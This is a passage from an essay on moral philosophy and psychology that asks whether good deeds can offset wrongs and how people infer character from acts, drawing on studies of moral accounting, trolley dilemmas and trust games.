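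Assuming that a later good deed cannot make a wrong permissible, Foerster questions whether it can still restore the person's overall standing. The argument that it can is that bad deeds make people worse and good deeds make them better. But on one leading theory, people deserve praise for a good deed only to the extent that they do it for the reasons that make it good. The reason to donate to animal charities is that it helps animals. If Jeff donates only to keep his own moral account in balance, he deserves no praise that could offset the blame.

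Foerster still thinks this kind of offsetting is possible, because people usually have several motives. Jeff may want to avoid leaving the world worse than he found it, which arguably involves caring about animals. Even someone who gives a kidney to a stranger mainly to offset his wrongs may also care a little about the stranger. Foerster suggests that 5 percent of the full praise for such a gift would outweigh the blame for eating meat.

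The same discount makes murder very hard to offset. If Gwen's motives earned her only 5 percent of the full credit, the nineteen lives she saved would count as 0.95, and her score would fall only from 20 to 19.05. She would have to save four hundred people to cancel one killing. The subtraction rule does not account for this, because a saved life earns the same credit whatever the rescuer's motive.

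It also needs some limit on what counts as a good deed. Gwen has refrained from murdering thousands of people, and she had a strong moral reason not to murder any of them, but nobody would subtract those omissions from her score. Foerster mentions a possible restriction: only deeds beyond the call of duty can offset anything.

### Whether serious wrongs can be offset

The philosopher Amanda Askell asked how far offsetting could go, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Axiology, Morality, Law* on Slate Star Codex. He illustrates the worry by asking whether someone could kill an enemy and then pay to save somebody else's life, or whether Bill Gates could destroy cities for fun and build better ones elsewhere.

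Askell's conclusion, which Alexander quotes, is that we may at best offset trivial wrongs. She gives three reasons that someone who judges acts by the harm they do could accept:

- The more immoral an act is, the less likely it is that doing it and then offsetting it is the best available option.
- It would be terrible to live in a society where people could behave immorally as long as they compensated for it.
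- People who get used to offsetting their wrongs will usually do less good than people who try to be as moral as they can.

She admits that all these reasons depend on how the world happens to be, and thinks this should concern people who hold such views.

Alexander agrees about the cities but doesn't think the dividing line is how serious the act is. He can't imagine anyone objecting if someone built a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year and paid for projects that prevent 1.1 million tons. Spitting in a stranger's face does much less harm, yet he would be uncomfortable about offsetting it with a donation to a fund that prevents spitting, even if the fund worked. He explains the difference by distinguishing *axiology*, which concerns how good the world is, from *morality*, which he treats as a set of rules that let people live together and trust each other. Making the world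 better is enough to compensate for emitting carbon, which makes the world worse but breaks no such rule, but it isn't enough for spitting or murder, because they break the rules.

This explains the two examples, but it makes whether a wrong can be offset depend on which rules a society already has. Alexander thinks people can offset eating meat because nobody expects them not to eat it. By that reasoning, a master in a society with no rule against beating servants could beat one and make up for it by donating to a hospital.

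Perhaps a better explanation is that the stranger has a complaint of his own. Preventing someone else from spitting does nothing for him, just as the survival of nineteen others does nothing for the man Gwen killed. The power plant may be different because the projects remove the harm itself. If total carbon falls, perhaps nobody is worse off, and by Foerster's first condition there is nothing left to offset.

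Alexander allows exceptions when the numbers are enormous, such as a murder that cured all cancer forever. But that murder would be the means to the cure, as Ravi's killing was the means to saving his patients, rather than a wrong offset by a separate good deed. In Askell's example, which is closer to Gwen's case, someone gives her sister a paper cut and then devotes her life to saving thousands of people. This seems acceptable mainly because a paper cut is so minor.

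### How people combine good and bad deeds

*Principles of moral accounting* (Johnson and Ahn, 2021) reports nine studies of how people judge someone who does both harm and good. Most of the harms were fairly minor, such as dropping litter, using plastic bags or taking a long flight, though some involved fraud or racial discrimination. Participants rated how much blame or praise the person deserved on a scale from −5 (blame) to 5 (praise).

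The first study compared people who only did harm with people who also did an equal amount of good, such as someone who dropped two pounds of litter and later picked up two pounds. Participants assigned much less blame when the person had also done good, but the average rating stayed below zero, so the good deed did not fully cancel an equal harm.

Doubling the good deed made much less difference. Johnson and Ahn found that offsetting the harm once improved the ratings by 1.07 standard deviations, while picking up four pounds of litter instead of two improved them by only 0.25. Even the people who did twice as much good as harm did not, on average, receive praise.

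The order of the deeds also mattered. Participants were harsher on someone who picked up litter and then dropped some than on someone who did the same things in the opposite order. Johnson and Ahn suggest that making amends after doing harm looks to people like remorse, while doing harm after good looks like a sense of entitlement. They also cite an earlier finding that people give far more weight to what someone did near the end of life than to what they did before.

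How closely the good deed matched the bad one had a smaller effect. People who had littered received less blame if they then picked up litter in the same neighbourhood than if they did so in another city. Mowing a neighbour's lawn seemed to reduce blame even less, but the difference between that and picking up litter in another city could have been due to chance.

A simple subtraction rule predicts none of these results. Johnson and Ahn think people mainly use the deeds to judge character. In one study, participants read a short biography of someone who had done some harm and then offset it. Some read about a regular volunteer at a homeless shelter, and others about someone who cheated on a partner and often lied to relatives. Participants blamed the cheat more, even though the harm and the offsetting deed were the same. Ratings of how much harm the deeds did also helped predict blame, so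 character was not the only influence.

*Moral contamination* (2022) reports that how people see a good deed depends on the past record of the person who did it, while how they see a bad deed does not. If that is right, people do not give each good deed a fixed value and then add it to the rest.

### Why one very bad deed counts for so much

Even when a record contains only bad deeds, the worst ones influence the judgment of the person more than the others. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked students to judge pairs of acts. One group first rated single acts on a nine-point scale, where lower scores meant the act was more wrong. Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth scored 8.79, and poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barked scored 1.95. A person who averaged the two scores equally would give the pair 5.37.

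Averaging predicted the ratings of pairs quite well, but when the two acts differed greatly, students rated the pair closer to the worse act than the average implied. This gap grew with the difference between the acts. In the first experiment, 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern individually.

We should not grade people by the average seriousness of their wrongs, because doing another wrong could then improve a person's grade. If Gwen has done one wrong with a seriousness of 20, telling a small lie with a seriousness of 0.1 would lower her average to 10.05.

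Riskey and Birnbaum (1974) studied judgments of people who had done both good and bad deeds. In *Distributional Theories of Impression Formation*, Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992) summarize the study as finding that people who have done one very bad deed still seem immoral after a number of very moral ones. Johnson and Ahn describe the same research a little less absolutely, saying that it takes many good deeds to restore such a person's reputation, if it can be restored at all. Their own second study points in the same direction, though the bad deed in it was littering, which is relatively minor.

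Mellers and colleagues explain such results by how much each piece of information tells us. An intelligent person may be pleasant or unpleasant, but nearly everyone dislikes a cruel person, so the word "cruel" leaves less room for doubt. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the values of two pieces of information, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how uncertain each leaves us, the overall impression is:

(*s*₁/σ₁ + *s*₂/σ₂) / (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)

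Suppose a bad deed has a value of −4 with an uncertainty of 1, and a good deed has a value of 4 with an uncertainty of 3. The overall impression is −2 rather than 0, because the bad deed gets three times the weight. If the formula also applies to longer lists, three such good deeds would bring the impression to 0. So under this explanation, enough good deeds can make up for a bad one.

Mellers and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to imagine a hundred people with a certain trait and say how many they would like or dislike. As expected, the answers varied less for unfavourable traits than for favourable ones. But participants were judging whom they would like based on single adjectives, not deeds.

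The Cognitive Science Society's more recent *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, by Landy and Perry, summarizes five studies of how people judge moral character from traits such as honesty, helpfulness, compassion, loyalty and responsibility. It reaches a simpler conclusion, that people roughly take an unweighted average of everything relevant they know. This seems to conflict with the earlier findings, but the studies looked at traits that people show more or less often. People may average ordinary failings, such as seldom being compassionate, but treat terrible deeds, such as murder, differently.

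Giving bad deeds more weight may be sensible if people are trying to work out what someone is like, but none of this proves that they are right to do so.

### When deeds are only evidence

All five rules are ways of grading the record itself. But if we want to judge someone's character, the record is only evidence, and we need to ask how much we can learn from each deed.

A deed is strong evidence of bad character if bad people are much more likely to do it than good people. Suppose that 90 percent of callous people and 80 percent of decent people tell at least twenty small lies. Learning that Liam has told that many raises the odds that he is callous by a factor of only 90/80, or 1.125. Suppose also that one callous person in a thousand kills for money, but only one decent person in a million does. Learning that Gwen killed for money raises the odds that she is callous by a factor of a thousand.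 A single murder can therefore be stronger evidence of bad character than a long list of small lies.

This also removes the problem of small lies adding up to the equivalent of a murder. Once we know that Liam often tells small lies, we learn almost nothing new from the next one. Even ten thousand of them would give us no reason to think he would kill anyone. Counting is still useful because repetition shows a habit, but we also need to know how often he had the chance to lie, since twenty lies in a week suggest a different character from twenty in fifty years.

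On this view, good deeds are further evidence of what a person is like, not compensation for wrongs. If Gwen gave away her inheritance because she was horrified by the murder she had committed, the gift is a sign that she has changed. If she did it to impress a parole board, it shows very little. If she planned the gift before the murder, as a way to earn permission to kill, it might even count against her. The order of the deeds ought to matter, as it did to Johnson and Ahn's participants, because later deeds are better evidence of what someone is like now.

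A person's worst deed is a good guide to their character when hardly any decent person would do it, as with killing for money, but a poor one when people of very different kinds might do the same thing. Ravi may be a ruthless man who thinks of his patients as spare parts, or he may have been desperate to save five people he cared about, and we cannot tell which from the killing alone.

A threshold becomes something like a standard of proof, which can reasonably vary with what we are deciding and how bad a mistake would be. We might refuse to hire a babysitter on fairly weak evidence that she is cruel, but want much stronger evidence before telling everyone that she is a bad person.

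Some people will object that a record is more than evidence. Suppose Gwen really has changed, and for forty years has been as kind and honest as anyone. If only her present character matters, she is now a good woman, and the murder is outdated evidence. Her victim's children might accept everything we say about her character and still think she must answer for the murder. A person's record can matter in this way even when it no longer helps us predict what she will do.

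The two ways of judging also give different verdicts when someone has bad character but a clean record. Suppose Gwen's brother set out to kill the same man for the same reason, found that the man had gone on holiday, and never got another chance. A killing would not count against him under any of the five rules. But someone who knew the whole story would have no reason to trust him with a spare key over Gwen as she was on the day of the murder, and might well prefer Gwen as she is now.

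## What choosing the lesser harm shows about a person's character

Gwen's brother has a clean record only because his intended victim was away. People who choose the lesser of two harms can also look better than they are, because different motives can lead to the same choice.

Suppose three bank clerks face the gang from the earlier example, which will kill a customer if it learns where he lives. All three hand over the customer's savings and keep his address secret. The caring clerk wants the customer to live. The indifferent clerk doesn't care what happens to the customer, but has the savings account open on his screen and would need longer to find the address. The greedy clerk knows the gang will pay him a share of the savings.

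The philosopher Nomy Arpaly explains such differences with an account of *moral worth*, the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that people deserve this credit only if they respond to the reasons that make the act right, and deserve more of it the more deeply they care about those reasons. None of the clerks did the right thing, because they should have refused the gang altogether. But we can still compare their reasons for giving up the savings rather than the address. The best reason was that the customer would otherwise die, and only the caring clerk responded to it.

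In Arpaly's best-known example, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although Huck believes he ought to turn him in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being, even though he could not explain this. Similarly, a clerk might despise himself as a coward for giving in and still deserve some credit for protecting the customer's life. People's accounts of their own motives are therefore not always reliable.

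A better guide is what each clerk would have done if the options had been slightly different:

| Situation | Caring clerk | Indifferent clerk | Greedy clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings are quicker to hand over, and the gang pays for them | Savings | Savings | Savings |
| Address is quicker to hand over, but the gang pays for the savings | Savings | Address | Savings |
| Savings are quicker to hand over, but the gang pays for the address | Savings | Savings | Address |

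We rarely see someone make the same choice three times, but other evidence can help reveal their character. The caring clerk would probably look for a way to give the gang nothing, and would warn the customer as soon as it was safe. The greedy clerk might be slow to call the police.

Without such evidence, choosing the lesser harm usually shows very little about a person's character. Suppose 99 percent of clerks who care about their customers would give up the savings, and so would 90 percent of those who don't. Learning that a clerk gave up the savings raises the odds that he cares by a factor of only 1.1. Learning that he gave up the address instead raises the odds that he doesn't care by a factor of ten, since 10 percent of uncaring clerks would do this and only 1 percent of caring ones.

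### The less bad act and the worse person

If some acts are stronger evidence of character than others, the person who commits the worse act need not be the worse person. In *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) asked 68 students about two men who each learned that his girlfriend had been unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend, and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat.

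The students compared the men on a scale from 1 (definitely the man who beat his girlfriend) to 7 (definitely the man who beat the cat), with 4 as the midpoint. Their answers about whose actions were more immoral averaged 3.04, so they thought beating the girlfriend was worse. But their answers about character, such as who was more sadistic and who had less empathy, averaged 4.47, so they thought the man who beat the cat was the worse person. About three quarters of the students showed this pattern individually.

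A second experiment, with 273 adults, produced the same result when each participant read about only one of the men and judged either his act or his character:

| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Beat his girlfriend | Beat her cat |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the act was | 79.98 | 73.03 |
| How bad the man's character was | 51.03 | 61.42 |

Rarity alone does not seem to explain why people draw stronger conclusions from beating a cat. The students thought it was rarer than beating a partner, but those who thought so most strongly were no more likely to judge the man's character harshly. Tannenbaum and colleagues also point out that cruelty to animals strongly predicts other antisocial behaviour, so the inference may have some basis. That does not show that the man who beat the cat was the worse person, since violence towards a partner is also a bad sign.

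Neither man in the experiments was choosing the lesser of two harms, which affects what we can learn from them. Suppose a man is about to hit his girlfriend, stops himself, and kicks the cat instead. He has still done something cruel, but he has shown that he cares at least a little whether he hurts her. The same act can suggest a different character once we know which alternative the person rejected.

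People may pay more to avoid hiring someone whose choices reveal bad priorities. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 81 adults to choose between two candidates to run a company, one who wanted a salary of $2 million and one who wanted $1 million plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. Participants rated their preference from −3 (the $2 million candidate) to 3 (the cheaper candidate). The average was 0.83 when the bonus was cash, −0.54 when it was a marble table, and −1.04 when it was a marble table engraved with the candidate's own portrait. The bonus cost the same in all three cases, but participants thought asking for a table revealed more about the candidate.

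### Pushing a man off a footbridge

In 2013, Eric Uhlmann, Luke Zhu and David Tannenbaum reported that people may think it is right to sacrifice one life to save several, and still think worse of the character of someone who does it. The researchers attributed this partly to people's belief that the person lacks empathy.

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested whether people also trust such a person less. They used the footbridge case, in which Adam can stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers only by pushing a large stranger onto the track. Participants read two other people's opinions of the case. One endorsed pushing the stranger because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". The other rejected it because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences".

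In the first experiment, 195 people rated the person who rejected the killing as much more moral and trustworthy. Later experiments added a *trust game*, in which the participant receives a small amount of money and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Someone who expects the partner to keep everything should send nothing.

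Everett and colleagues then varied the dilemma. In the trapdoor version, Adam flips a switch that drops the stranger onto the track, so he doesn't have to touch him. In the switch version, he diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker. In the last version, a soldier caught in an enemy trap begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death, and the commander can prevent that only by stabbing him.

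| Dilemma | Participants | Share of money sent to a partner who rejected the killing | Share sent to a partner who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Trapped soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The small difference in the switch case could be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. So endorsing a killing does not always make people distrust someone. In another experiment with 740 people, 70 percent of those who read the footbridge case wanted a partner who had rejected the killing, while 64 percent of those who read the switch case wanted a partner who had endorsed it.

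Everett and colleagues attribute the pattern to respect for persons. Pushing or dropping the stranger uses his body as a tool to save others, which Kant's second test forbids. Diverting the trolley kills a worker, but the plan would succeed just as well if he were not there. Stabbing the soldier seems to respect his wishes.

The soldier case also suggests that trusting someone differs from admiring them. Participants sent more money to the partner who endorsed the mercy killing, but rated the partner who rejected it as more moral. Perhaps they admired the refusal to kill but preferred to deal with someone who would listen to what they wanted.

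These experiments are about people who gave an opinion and a reason for it, and nobody had pushed anyone. Someone who says that five lives are better than one may sound as if they find the answer obvious. They can also sound as if they are playing down a killing, which people dislike even when the comparison is accurate.

### Leaders in a pandemic

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett (2018) separated two consequentialist beliefs. One is that we may harm some people to help a larger number. The other is that everyone's well-being matters equally, whether or not they are close to us. Everett, Colombatto and a large international team used this distinction to study trust in leaders during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their final sample, from late 2020, was 23,929 people in 22 countries.

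Three of the dilemmas involved harming or restricting some people for the general good, for example by giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first. The other two were about whether to share medicine and protective equipment with other countries or keep them for a country's own citizens. Each participant read about leaders who took one side or the other and gave a reason, and 17,591 people provided usable ratings of trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

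| Type of dilemma | Trust in leaders who took the consequentialist side | Trust in leaders who took the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Harming some to help more | 3.35 | 4.95 |
| Helping everyone equally | 4.51 | 3.98 |

People therefore distrust leaders who are willing to sacrifice some people for others, but don't distrust leaders simply for trying to do the most good.

In a second task, 12,638 people voted for a leader who would control a group's donation to the children's charity UNICEF and could secretly keep some of it. The estimated chance of voting for the consequentialist was 21 percent after a dilemma about harming some people and 50 percent after one about helping everyone equally. A second planned analysis gave 30 and 49 percent, but that difference did not reach the team's threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence from voting is weaker than the evidence from ratings.

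The pandemic dilemmas are more realistic than dilemmas about pushing strangers off bridges, but the harms in them vary more. Requiring people to carry tracking devices restricts their privacy, which is a very different harm from denying an old man a ventilator. The leaders' speeches also differed in tone. The leader who would give everyone equal access to ventilators said "we cannot abandon our most vulnerable", which might win trust regardless of the policy.

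### Trusting people who agree with us

In 2017, Bostyn and Roets tried to repeat the 2016 experiments on trust. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this attempt and counts it as successful. But Bostyn and Roets later reached a different conclusion with a third researcher.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, tested how far trust depends on the details of the dilemma and on participants' own moral views. They recruited 1,400 people and analysed the answers of 930. Most of the others failed a comprehension question about the trust game, which the researchers admit may have been confusing.

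Participants read about gas leaking into a hospital room with several patients. A doctor could divert the gas into another room, where it would harm one soldier. Participants then played trust games with eight partners, four who favoured sacrificing the soldier and four who opposed it. They rated partners who agreed with them higher than partners who disagreed, by 1.22 points on a five-point scale if they favoured the sacrifice themselves and by about 0.79 points if they opposed it. With ten credits to share, they also gave more to partners who agreed with them, by 2.66 and about 1.49 credits respectively.

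Most participants favoured sacrificing the soldier, so on average they placed more trust in partners who would sacrifice him. They trusted these partners more when the sacrifice would save ten patients rather than three, but this effect was much smaller than the effect of a partner agreeing with them. It made no detectable difference whether the doctor had caused the leak by accident, or whether harming the soldier was a means to saving the patients. The second result counts against the explanation based on respect for persons, although the soldier was harmed through a complicated arrangement of alarms and vents, which is less vivid than pushing someone.

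Agreement does not fully explain the earlier experiments' results. Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves mostly trusted both kinds of partner equally, and in one experiment they expected a partner who rejected the killing to return more money. Bostyn and colleagues studied only one dilemma in their main experiment, but in their pilot study of 272 people, which included the footbridge case, participants also preferred people who agreed with them.

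The study of leaders adjusted for participants' policy preferences, but this does not necessarily remove an effect of agreement, which depends on both the participant's view and the leader's. If most people oppose taking ventilators from the old, a leader who proposes it will lose trust partly because they disagree with him.

### Hesitation, reluctance and money

Observers also look at how quickly people choose. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, told 119 people about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. One decided quickly what to do, and the other only after long thought. Participants thought the quick man had worse character than the slow one if both kept the money, and better character if both handed in the wallet.

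Critcher and colleagues think a quick decision suggests certainty, and certainty suggests that the person had no strong motive to choose otherwise. They tested this with 553 students, who read about Pamela, a poor mother whose wealthy employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. Pamela suspects he may abuse the boy, and she takes either three seconds or three days to decide. When she accepted within three seconds, students thought she cared more about money, relative to protecting her child, than when she took three days. They thought somewhat better of her character when she refused quickly than when she refused slowly, but that difference could have been due to chance.

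In both stories one option was clearly wrong, so hesitation meant being tempted by it. In a tradeoff case, hesitation can mean a person sees how much is at stake on both sides. Everett and colleagues told 292 people that a partner had found the footbridge question either very easy or very difficult. Participants thought a partner who endorsed the push was more moral if he had found the question difficult, though they still preferred partners who rejected it. How difficult he had found the question had no clear effect on how much money they sent him, which may be sensible, since anyone can say a decision was hard.

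How people judge hesitation also depends on what is being weighed. In 2000 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published experiments about a hospital administrator. In one version he must choose which of two sick children to save, which Tetlock calls a *tragic* tradeoff. In another he must choose between saving one child and keeping the money for the hospital's other needs, a *taboo* tradeoff. People thought better of an administrator who agonized over the two children, but worse of one who agonized over the child and the money, even if he saved the child.

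This reaction makes sense if the administrator wants the money for a new car park. It makes less sense if the money would buy equipment that saves ten other children, because then the choice is also between lives. An administrator who refuses to consider the cost may seem kinder than one who weighs it, only because nobody can yet name the ten children.

### Whether observers are right

How strongly someone objects to killing the stranger and how much they want to save the five both affect whether they would push him. Suppose we could measure both attitudes from 0 to 10, and that people push only if the desire to save the five is stronger.

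| Person | Aversion to killing | Concern for the five | Pushes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| Boris | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Clara | 8 | 3 | No |
| Denis | 1 | 0 | No |

Asha is as averse to killing as Clara, but she pushes because she cares much more about the five. Boris also pushes, mainly because killing hardly bothers him. Clara doesn't push. Denis doesn't either, but only because he doesn't care about anyone. Someone who sees only their choices will probably trust Clara and Denis more than Asha and Boris, although Asha seems to be the best person of the four.

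So how much we should distrust people who push depends on how many of them are like Boris. Some evidence suggests that such people are fairly common. Everett and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who rejected sacrifices tended to have fewer antisocial traits. They also cite research in which people who endorsed sacrificing one person to save many were less averse to harming others in everyday situations where the harm served no greater good.

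But these are average differences, and they mostly come from people's answers to questions about imaginary cases. They don't show that someone who endorses a sacrifice will later treat others badly. In 2018 Valerio Capraro and colleagues found that participants expected people who rejected the killing in the trapdoor dilemma to be more trustworthy and more generous to strangers, but in money games those people were no more trustworthy or generous than people who accepted it.

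The gas leak experiment gives another reason for doubt. Participants put more trust in partners who agreed with them about the sacrifice. But the partners did not know the senders' views, so those views could not affect how much money they returned. At least one group of participants must therefore have been wrong about which partners were more trustworthy, and both were wrong if there was no difference.

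We can also distrust someone without thinking that they have a bad character. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation between Molly Crockett and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Kahneman explains that a consequentialist might decide to break a rule when dealing with you. Asha may be a better person than Clara and still be more likely to give the money I lend her to a famine charity instead of paying me back. That gives me a reason to lend to Clara instead, but no reason to call Asha callous.

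This kind of caution is reasonable when lending money, but less so in emergencies. In the footbridge case, six people are in danger or could be put in danger. If I were equally likely to be any of them, I would have a five-in-six chance of being someone Asha would save and Clara would let die. I might still object to being saved in that way, but I could hardly complain that Asha did not care about me.

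If the sacrifice is right, distrusting people who make it also gives them a reason to let more people die to protect their reputations. Everett and Colombatto suggest that leaders might think carefully before speaking publicly about dilemmas that policy cannot resolve, because their views could reduce trust in their advice on other matters. That might help a health minister who wants people to wear masks. But if leaders keep quiet about a choice they still have to make, such as who gets a ventilator, citizens will not know their reasons and cannot challenge them.

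Choosing to sacrifice someone is at most weak evidence of bad character, and other facts can easily outweigh it. If Asha looked desperately for another way to stop the trolley, and afterwards did what she could for the stranger's family, those actions are much better evidence of her character than the push alone. We should be more suspicious of her if she pushed the stranger when she could have pulled a brake.

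### What the flat view implies about these choices

The flat view applies to Asha's case only if pushing the stranger is wrong. If it is, the view implies that pushing him to save five people is as serious as pushing him to steal his watch. Any difference between Asha and the thief must then come from their motives or character.

People ordinarily treat the seriousness of an act and the character of the person as separate questions, as a defender of the flat view needs them to, but they do not treat all wrong acts as equally serious. Participants who judged the two angry boyfriends rated beating the girlfriend as a worse act than beating the cat, even though they thought the man who beat the cat was the worse person.

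The Stoics would reject the rest of the pattern too. On their strict version of the two-grade view, Asha, Boris, Clara and Denis are all equally bad unless one of them is a sage. But participants in the experiments clearly saw degrees of good and bad character, and they judged a person differently depending on how long the decision took and how hard it was.

Someone who holds the flat view without the two-grade view can still praise the caring clerk. If the clerk believes that all wrongs are equally serious, his choice may even be better evidence that he cared about the customer. He cannot have given up the savings just to make his own wrong less serious, as a clerk who thinks some wrongs are worse than others might. So unless he was lazy, greedy or afraid of a longer prison sentence, he probably wanted the customer to live.
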